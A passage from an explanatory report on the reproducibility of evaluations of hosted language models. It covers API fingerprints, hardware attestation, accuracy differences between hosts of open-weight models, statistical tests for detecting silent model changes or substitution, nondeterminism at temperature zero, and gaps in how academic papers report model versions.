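Google may do something similar, though the evidence is slight. In *gemini-3.5-flash alias intermittently returns 404* (2026), a user of Google's developer forum described sending 25 identical requests to gemini-3.5-flash on 29 May. Seventeen failed with an error that named an internal build of the model, and the other eight succeeded. The user inferred that Google was dividing requests among several builds. A temporary routing fault could also explain the pattern, and one user's report isn't enough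 to distinguish the two explanations.

### What a new fingerprint shows

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference for evaluation claims, even with a dated snapshot, and their data support this. They also write that the figures undermine the assumption that dated names lead to a consistent serving configuration, which is correct if "configuration" includes every detail of the machines and software. The study does not show that OpenAI changed the weights of a dated snapshot, or that the model's behaviour changed in any way that would matter to a user.

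A fingerprint covers the weights, the infrastructure and other settings together, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what goes into it. A new code could mean new weights, a different type of chip or a software update. The paper reports how the codes varied, but not whether the answers varied with them. Ristea and Mavroudis later discuss how to detect changes from a model's answers, and they describe this infrastructure variation as noise that a good method must not treat as evidence of a new model.

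Changes in hardware or software can still affect an answer. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips may add up a model's numbers in different orders. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

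Outputs can differ even when the fingerprint stays the same. OpenAI's explanation of the feature included an example with five identical requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars. The temperature was 0, the seed was fixed and all five answers had the same fingerprint, but they included four different texts.

The large number of fingerprints also makes a mismatch uninformative. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of a name's fingerprints. Two requests picked at random from the two months have the same fingerprint with probability

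p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ (largest share) × (p₁ + p₂ + …) = largest share

For gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the largest share was 10.2%, so at least 89.8% of such pairs had different fingerprints. Suppose that none of this variation affected the model's behaviour. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that the behaviour has changed since an earlier study then sees a new fingerprint. Even if a real change always produced a new fingerprint, the updated probability would be at most

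0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.898) ≈ 0.22

The new fingerprint has told the researcher almost nothing.

A tester could find out whether the differences matter by recording the fingerprint with every answer in an ordinary evaluation and comparing scores between fingerprints. Suppose the emergency test ran 58 times, producing 11,600 answers with an overall pass rate of 90%. The most common fingerprint of the August snapshot would account for about 1,180 of them. If the answers were independent, the difference between its pass rate and that of the rest would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of two points would be hard to attribute to chance. Without such a gap, the configurations could still differ in many ways that don't affect this particular claim.

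How much a difference matters also depends on the claim. A rounding error could be enough to disprove a claim that a model gives exactly the same answer each time, while a claim that it recognises about 90% of emergencies could still hold after hundreds of changes to the serving software. Evidence that behaviour changed under a dated name has to come from the behaviour itself, as when the effect mentioned earlier disappeared under gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between May and June 2026.

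The study will be difficult to extend to newer models. OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface, the Responses API. GPT-6.2 can call tools only through that interface, so tests of it as a tool-using agent will have no fingerprints to record. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a forum user pointed out that the seed setting is also missing from the Responses API. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related controls in July 2026, and Anthropic removed the same three from its API in October. OpenAI had also scheduled one of the six tested names, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, for shutdown on 23 October.

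### Cryptographic attestation

A provider could offer something much closer to a hash. Ristea and Mavroudis propose cryptographic attestation, in which special hardware vouches for the configuration that produced an answer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is designed to stop even the machine's operator from secretly altering the software inside. A simplified version would work like this:

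1. The provider loads the model's weights, serving software and settings into the protected area.
2. The hardware calculates a hash, m, from everything the provider loaded.
3. The protected area creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, which can sign messages, and releases the public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains m and the public key. This report ties the key to one configuration.
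5. The protected area signs each answer with the private key.
6. The user's software checks the signature on the report, then uses the public key to check the signature on the answer. Finally, it compares m with the hash in the test record.

If all the checks succeed, the user knows that the answer came from the configuration the tester recorded. The user never sees the weights and can learn nothing useful about them from m. An auditor who examined a model before its release could publish m with the findings, and customers could check on launch day whether they were getting the same system. This check would be stronger than the written confirmation Arena now asks for.

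Attestation would also catch a provider trying to hide a change. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that learns which prompts outsiders use for checking, then tunes a new configuration to answer those prompts as the old one did. Tests of the answers could miss the switch, but the hash would still change because it depends on the configuration, not on what the model writes.

The proof covers only what goes into the hash. If a safety filter or a router runs outside the protected area, the provider can change it without changing m. Attestation also shows only which system answered, not whether that system is safe or whether the original test was any good.

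Including everything in the hash means that every software update would produce a new value of m. If OpenAI's services really run on dozens of configurations at a time, an auditor might have to approve dozens of hashes and keep adding to the list. A provider could reduce this work by issuing separate hashes for the weights and the serving software. Users could then see that the weights had stayed the same after a speed improvement, and decide whether the new software mattered for the claim they relied on.

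Users would still have to trust the provider to set up the protected area correctly and run it honestly. Attestation makes later tampering detectable, but offers no protection if the provider controls the whole system that issues and checks the reports. Users must also trust the hardware maker, because everything else depends on its keys and chip design.

The main obstacle is the cost of running large models this way for millions of customers, which would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing the keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say no such key-management system yet exists for AI services. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a provider prove mathematically that it had used a model with a particular hash, without revealing the model.

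Both methods need the provider's cooperation. Ristea and Mavroudis think attestation suits regulated uses best, because providers there have a reason to cooperate with auditors. Researchers without that cooperation can only compare a model's answers over time, which may reveal an ordinary update but cannot prove that two systems are identical.

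## The same open-weight model on different hosts

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, check the files against a hash and run the same weights years later. But large open-weight models need costly hardware, so many people pay a host, a company that serves the model over an API. Like OpenAI's customers, they can't see which weights or settings their provider uses.

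### How a host can change a model's answers

Even an honest host makes many choices that affect a model's answers. One is quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 50 gigabytes at four, so it runs on fewer chips. Rounding the weights this way slightly changes the probability of each word.

The host also applies a chat template, a set of rules that turns a conversation into one long text with markers for who is speaking. The model learned one format in training and may make mistakes if the markers differ. To use a tool such as web search, the model writes a tool call in its output, and software called a parser must recognise the call and pass it on. Hosts also limit how much a model can read or write. A reasoning model that reaches the limit too early may give no answer, as Gemma did in the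 Korean translation study.

### Moonshot's checks on hosts of Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed its open-weight model Kimi K2 to work with tools. *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes a test the company built after users complained about unreliable tool calls. The test compares each host with Moonshot's own API on 4,000 requests.

One measure is whether K2 calls a tool on the same requests. If the official API makes A calls, the host makes H calls, and B requests lead to a call on both, the score is

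F1 = 2B / (A + H)

The other measure is the share of the host's calls that follow the format each tool requires. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025 for K2-0905, one version of the model.

| Host or software | Tool calls | Agreement with official API (F1) | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 84% on average between its own runs | 100% |
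| Fireworks | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | 1,325 | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang (open-source software) | 1,269 | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

K2's answers vary by chance, so even the official API's results differ somewhat between runs. Moonshot therefore accepts any F1 score above 80%. Nebius made so few tool calls that it could not have scored above 67% even if all of them had matched the official API's. Its actual score means it called a tool on about 485 of the 1,274 requests where the official API did.

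The F1 score only weakly penalizes hosts that call tools too often. On a later model, K2 Thinking, the host Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API. Chutes still scored 68.1%, not far below that model's acceptance threshold of 73%. A host that called a tool on every request would have scored 65.7%.

A host's good result with one model is also weak evidence that it will do well with another. All of DeepInfra's calls were valid with K2-0905, but only 86.9% were with K2 Thinking.

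Moonshot AI competes with these hosts for customers, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes the company's API alongside the results. Moonshot published half of the test requests, so hosts and customers can check part of its work.

### Why K2 failed on standard software

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces what went wrong when an engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. In the first attempt K2 made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API.

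The biggest problem was that vLLM did not pass the chat template a setting that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn, so K2 often carried on the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template could not handle, which left stray code in the prompt. K2 sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" when the parser required "functions.search:2", so the parser discarded the call. Moonshot's API avoids this by correcting the labels in earlier messages before they reach K2.

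After Moonshot fixed the template, K2 on vLLM made 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the user had not offered in that request. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts K2 to the offered tools as it generates output, but vLLM had no equivalent.

The official API's perfect format score therefore reflects this extra software as well as the weights. Together AI and three other hosts scored between 72% and 73%, close to the results for plain vLLM and SGLang, so they may have been serving K2 exactly as published, on standard software. Their customers still received broken calls, but the scores are not evidence that these hosts swapped or degraded the model.

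Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with its K2.6 model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many odd benchmark scores came from using the wrong temperature and related settings, but differences between Moonshot's API and other hosts were also widespread. The new checks include long mathematics problems, which reveal damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

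### OpenAI's gpt-oss on 15 hosts

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Later that month, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described surprising differences between its hosts in a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Scores varied most on competition mathematics, even when averaged over 32 runs per host. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by the blogger ndurner, reported that on a test of science questions the model scored 6.3 percentage points lower on Amazon Bedrock than on the leading host.

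A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a regular index of such differences. The company runs the published weights on hardware it controls as a reference, then reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the reference's accuracy. The index counts tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents equally. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the software version, number format and main settings behind each reference, so others can rebuild it. For a buyer checking whether a host preserves the model's capabilities, this reference is a better standard than an official API with its own additions.

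In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. The others were Novita (93%), Cerebras (92%), Groq (90%), Together AI (81%) and Google Vertex (78%). Amazon Bedrock, which had lagged in 2025, had the highest score.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. On the tool-calling test, some hosts scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. A host that scored 22% there but matched the reference on the other two tests would still get an overall score of (22/37 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 86%.

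The choice of host matters more for some models than for others. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference score when the index launched. GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on the academic questions when run on the hosts with the tightest output limits, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

### Model Equality Testing

A low benchmark score shows that a host does worse, but not whether it is serving the model it claims to. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, which means testing whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

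In their basic set-up, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one. They collected an average of ten answers per passage from a reference copy of the model and as many from the endpoint, meaning the model as one host serves it. They then compared answers to the same passage position by position. In simplified form, the similarity of two answers is the share of positions where they have the same character, and the distance between the two sets is

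D = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same source, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, so D should be close to zero.

Suppose the reference gives "cat" and "car", and the endpoint gives "dog" and "dot". Each pair matches in two of three positions, so the similarity within each set is 0.67. Between the sets, the only match is the final letter of "cat" and "dot", so the average similarity is 0.08. D is therefore 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.08, or about 1.17.

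To check whether that is more than chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two new sets and recalculates D. Repeating this many times shows how large D tends to be when the labels are random. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the original split gives the largest D, so the p-value here is one in three. Four answers are therefore too few to show a real difference, however different the words look, but 250 in each set can show one clearly.

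In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked versions of a model. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) When text was split into characters, as testers usually receive it from an API, the test was less sensitive to these changes but still detected every swap between model families.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. An endpoint failed if its output differed from that of the original weights at both full and 16-bit precision, at a significance level of 1%. If all 31 had served the unmodified weights, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance.

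| Host | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 |
| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI | 0 |

Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that no host saw the results before publication.

A failed test does not show why the outputs differ. The outputs of one of Perplexity's Llama models were about as far from those of the published weights as the outputs of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, were. But the sample answers suggest that its text was less varied, which a change of settings could also explain. A large distance also does not always mean worse answers, since distance was only moderately correlated with differences in coding accuracy.

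### Tracking changes from a single token

Gao and colleagues' method costs less than a dollar per test, but hourly checks on hundreds of endpoints would soon become expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper method for APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top candidate tokens. Because these values vary slightly between identical requests, the tester averages each one over several requests. The tester then compares the averages from two periods, again using shuffling to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

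To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by training them a little further, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
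|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices, which the paper gives as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. One output token an hour is 8,760 tokens a year, which cost about 11 cents, and the input adds another 4 cents. The method could detect a single step of further training. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

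On real APIs, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the 189 endpoints they monitored, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a one-in-three chance of changing during a six-month study. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

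They tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and found no changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected the many fingerprints for that snapshot later, in 2026. Still, the result is consistent with the possibility that much of the fingerprint variation has little effect on answers.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that uses "border inputs", which are prompts whose two most likely first output tokens are almost equally probable.

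A model gives each possible token a score. If only tokens A and B matter, the probability of A at temperature T is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B) / T))

If tokens A and B have exactly the same score, each appears half the time. Suppose a small update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so B almost never appears.

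The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends each of those prompts 50 times to get a baseline. Later checks use three answers to each of five prompts. One prompt isn't enough because, when two answers are equally likely, all three responses match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. On an expanded TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while the best competing method without log probabilities reached 0.88 for $67.

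Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Scripts that requested the old name got answers from the new model. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* notes that the switch was silent for anyone who missed the public announcement. Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change, even small ones, and to return log probabilities where they can.

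Neither method identifies what changed, and both depend on features that a provider can remove. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. B3IT needs a temperature close to zero, which customers cannot set on GPT-6 Astra and can no longer set on Anthropic's API.

### When a provider substitutes a model

The simplest check, asking a model what it is, doesn't work well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family but not their size or level of quantization. An instruction in the system prompt could also make one model claim to be another.

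More elaborate checks can expose crude substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer it. They identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by comparing its answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised, including two sold as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

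Passing LLMmap did not guarantee normal behaviour. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly on all three services, yet the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The study does not establish why.

Zhang and colleagues also set up endpoints whose true models they knew. Model Equality Testing missed 18.7% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the cases with no substitution. If one endpoint in ten served a substituted model, about a third of the endpoints it flagged would be serving the correct one.

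Subtle substitution is much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from eight-bit versions, but the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing detected quantization of three smaller models less than 20% of the time. That rate is far below Gao and colleagues' 77.4%, perhaps partly because their figure also covers watermarks and coarser quantization.

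A provider can also mix the two models. If it sends a share q of requests to the substitute, the observed distribution of answers is

(1 − q) × original + q × substitute = original + q × (substitute − original)

The difference from the original shrinks in proportion to q, and the distance D, which is based on a squared difference, shrinks in proportion to q². At q = 0.2, D is 4% of its value at q = 1. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with larger models, the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version.

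Providers could also recognise the tester's prompts, such as known benchmark questions, and answer them with the genuine model while sending other requests to a cheaper one. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" is especially easy to recognise.

### Public and private probes

One defence is to publish some of the test prompts and keep the rest private. Anyone can then repeat the test with the public prompts, and the tester can use the private ones to check whether a host gives the public ones special treatment. Moonshot released half of its K2 requests and still has about 2,000 private ones.

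A host that has learned to recognise the public half might produce 98% valid tool calls on it and 85% on the private half. With about 650 calls in each half, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could not plausibly explain it. This comparison works only if the two halves are equally difficult, which the tester can check by running both on a trusted copy of the model.

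A private probe is no longer fully private once the tester sends it, because the host can store it. Testers therefore need to replace probes regularly and make their requests look like ordinary traffic. B3IT makes replacement easier, since each tester can search for its own border inputs. But a one-token prompt at temperature 0 looks unusual whichever token it contains.

Readers cannot reproduce results from private prompts, so they also have to trust the tester. The tester could publish a hash of the prompts in advance and release them after retiring them, which would prove that nobody had chosen them to fit the results. Keeping prompts private does not help against a host that sends a random fifth of all requests to a cheaper model, because the host treats public and private prompts alike. Attestation could expose this substitution, but only if the host agreed to provide it.

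## Attempts to reproduce published studies of commercial models

Academic researchers usually have no stake in whether a company's model scores well, but many of their results depend on the same hosted systems. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether another team could reproduce such results. It reviews 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024: 78 from ICSE that ran experiments with language models, and seven from ASE that had earned a badge for their research materials from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

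Sixty-nine of the papers used OpenAI's models. Of those, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, but only five were complete enough to run. The team ran four of the five studies 30 times each and the most expensive one 15 times, without asking the original researchers for help. It counted an original result as reproducible if the result fell within a range estimated to cover 95% of the reruns.

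| Task in the original study | Reruns | Original results within the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 15 | None of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | 30 | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 30 | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 30 | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
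| Sorting system logs into types of event | 30 | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

### What the five reruns measured

The criterion is stricter when the reruns vary little. For one set-up in the security study, precision (the share of the model's warnings that were right) ranged from 50% to 82% across the reruns. The original 75% passed, as would almost any plausible figure. In the log study, the reruns barely differed, and six of the seven results that fell outside the range did so by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

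Full reproduction is also hard to achieve even when nothing has changed. If the original result were just one more run, it would have a 2/31 (6.5%) chance of being the highest or lowest of 31 runs. For a study with 32 independent results, all of them would fall between the highest and lowest reruns only (29/31)³² ≈ 12% of the time. The failure to reproduce any study fully is therefore weak evidence that the models had changed.

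The translation study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the best of the 15 reruns reached only 56%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The original paper did not state which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version. In Chen and colleagues' tests, that version put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. This might explain part of the drop, but nobody has checked. Angermeir's team also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, which could also have affected the result.

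The team also had to choose a model version for three of the other studies. The paper on regular expressions named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the team used a later snapshot. These reruns therefore tested whether the findings held for a model with the same general name, and were not strict reproductions. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between a fixed version and a successful rerun, but five studies are too few to reveal one.

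Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to recover, so most were ruled out before anyone sent a prompt. Among the 18 that had looked usable, six lacked files, six did not specify which versions of software libraries they needed, five had coding errors and five depended on retired models. Some had several of these problems. About half of the papers with the ACM's "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later.

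Model retirement was the only one of these obstacles specific to commercial models. A missing script would also have stopped a study of an open-weight model.

### Randomness at temperature zero

Researchers often set the temperature to zero and fix the seed to try to get the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws used in sampling, but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

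Because of rounding, the results of that arithmetic depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation between runs to batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. The paper rejects the common view that the main cause is a chip's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on one chip 1,000 times gave identical results.

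The software may divide a sum among the cores differently when a batch is small. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 at every step and ends with 1000. If it splits the numbers between two cores, one adds 1000 and 4 and rounds the result to 1000, the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. A prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost tied.

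Providers could prevent this by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises the lab's experiment. Ordinary software produced 80 different completions of one prompt, while the modified software produced one but ran more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of chips also affected how much the probabilities varied, and that 32-bit arithmetic largely removed this variation.

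Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured the effect on test scores. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and two versions of Llama 3 through commercial APIs with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without. The table shows three of GPT-4o's results with examples.

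| Questions | Same wording in all ten runs | Same choice in all ten runs | Right in some runs and wrong in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (250) | 46% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Professional accounting (282) | 4.6% | 66.7% | 31.2% |
| College mathematics (100) | 0% | 50% | 44% |

Many of these changes cancelled out within a run, so total scores varied less than individual answers. Even so, the gap between a model's best and worst runs reached 15 percentage points on some tasks. A reader who saw only one run per model could easily have ranked two models in the wrong order.

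Atil and colleagues could not inspect the providers' systems, so they could not establish why results varied. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, its results were the same every time, which suggests that the serving software caused the variation.

They did these tests in February 2025, on models that are now old. They found that longer answers were less stable, which is a concern for newer models that reason at length before answering. Researchers also cannot always set the temperature to zero any more. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, marks its temperature-zero results with an asterisk where they include reasoning models that accept only their default temperature.

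### Missing versions and dates

Researchers can measure randomness by running a test several times while the model is available, but later readers need to know what they ran. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology papers published between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Every paper named its model. Far fewer gave the other details:

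| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% |
| Temperature or a similar setting | 16.7% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |

Medical researchers published a reporting checklist for such studies, TRIPOD-LLM, in July 2024. The share of papers giving an exact version rose from 26.6% before it appeared to 28.7% afterwards, while the share giving full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is a weak test of the checklist, because many of the papers published in the next five months were probably already finished or under review when it came out.

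Other medical reviews found similar gaps. Only 39.4% of the 137 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reported the date of their queries. In *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, 18 of 30 studies reported either a version or an access date. Twenty-four of the 30 used the models through their public websites, where a date may be the best indication of the version.

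In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) found missing or vague version information in 32.2% of 640 software engineering papers. The rate was 40.8% among papers from 2025, and 50% among that year's papers with a badge for their research materials. These figures also count unversioned datasets and software libraries, so they do not show how many papers failed to identify the model. The rise over time may partly reflect a change in the sample, which came mainly from three top conferences for 2024 and 2025.

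Vague model names also cause problems in meta-analyses. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (October 2026) criticised a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care, arguing that "GPT-4" had referred to several snapshots over the period the analysis covered, so the pooled studies had not all tested the same version. In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that versions can differ but pointed out that health researchers routinely pool treatments that are not identical. They had also recorded the model version and evaluation date where the original studies supplied them.

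Reviewers can pool results from different model versions if they want an average across them, just as they can pool different doses of a drug. They can also check whether the version affects the result, but only among studies that reported the version, and the radiology audit suggests that most did not.

### Retired models

Good records do not help someone rerun a study if the provider has withdrawn the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), a self-audit from September 2026, shows how quickly this can happen. Sarkar had ranked eight language models by how consistently they returned the same list when asked for the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight ranked models.

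Sarkar had used all the models through a single commercial host, but they were open-weight, so other people could still run them. That would not restore the host's configuration, which Sarkar could not verify. When OpenAI retires a closed model, outsiders lose access to the weights as well. Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun a code-summarising study, but most of it had used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and they could not repeat that part.

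Sarkar also checked seven claims and assumptions behind the original study. Only one, that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model, remained strongly supported. To test the ranking, Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of these trials, but the top model, whose score came from three prompts, stayed first in only 68%.

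The other claims failed for various reasons:

- **The ranking did not depend on how Sarkar merged repeated measurements.** An equally reasonable rule changed four of the eight models' results.
- **Results settled down after a certain number of runs.** The answer depended on whether a tolerance of 0.05 meant 5% or 0.05 of an item.
- **DeepSeek and Zhipu models were inaccessible.** Sarkar's own software gave up after 60 seconds, which may have been too soon for models that reason at length.
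- **Consistent answers were correct answers.** One model was more consistent than another but less accurate.
- **Other people could rerun the study.** The host had withdrawn half of the ranked models.

Only the last of these failed because a model had been retired. Sarkar found the problems with the ranking, the merging rule and the tolerance by reanalysing existing data, so permanent access to every model would not have prevented them. This audit by one researcher covers one small study, so it does not show how common such errors are.

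### Whether closed models can support scientific claims

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that science should mostly avoid closed models, which people can use only through a provider's service. They give three reasons.

The "versioning problem" is that a closed model's name may later refer to a system that behaves differently. The "credit assignment" problem is that a product contains more than a language model, so when a chatbot does well at arithmetic, a hidden calculator may have done the work. The "information restriction" problem is that closed products return text but usually not the probabilities behind it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that a camper without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water. The most direct test is to compare the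 probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water", even if it would choose neither word. Asking the model which is more sensible also tests whether it understands the question.

How much these problems matter depends on the aim of the research:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
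| Measure a model's behaviour | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour using a model's outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour using a model's internals | No | Sometimes |

The first two rows are safe because they do not depend on the model's future behaviour. For example, a valid mathematical proof stays valid after the provider retires the model that wrote it. "Only in principle" means a provider would first have to solve one or more of the three problems, for instance by offering fixed versions, keeping them available and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all of this.

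The argument is strong for claims about language models in general. An undocumented product is a poor subject for a psychologist studying how a model's training affects its grammar. But Michaelov and colleagues are too confident when they write that companies which host open-weight models solve the versioning problem. Using a host is cheaper than running the models privately, but Sarkar's host withdrew most of the models within weeks, and Together AI redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model. Researchers get a fixed version only if they keep the weights and run them on hardware they control, or can verify what the host is running.

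A claim about a product has to be tested on that product, despite the general advice to avoid closed models. A study of Llama cannot establish what ChatGPT tells patients. Michaelov and colleagues accept this for research on how deployed systems affect people and the harm they may cause. The credit assignment problem also matters less when testing a product, because patients receive the whole product's answer, whichever component produced it.

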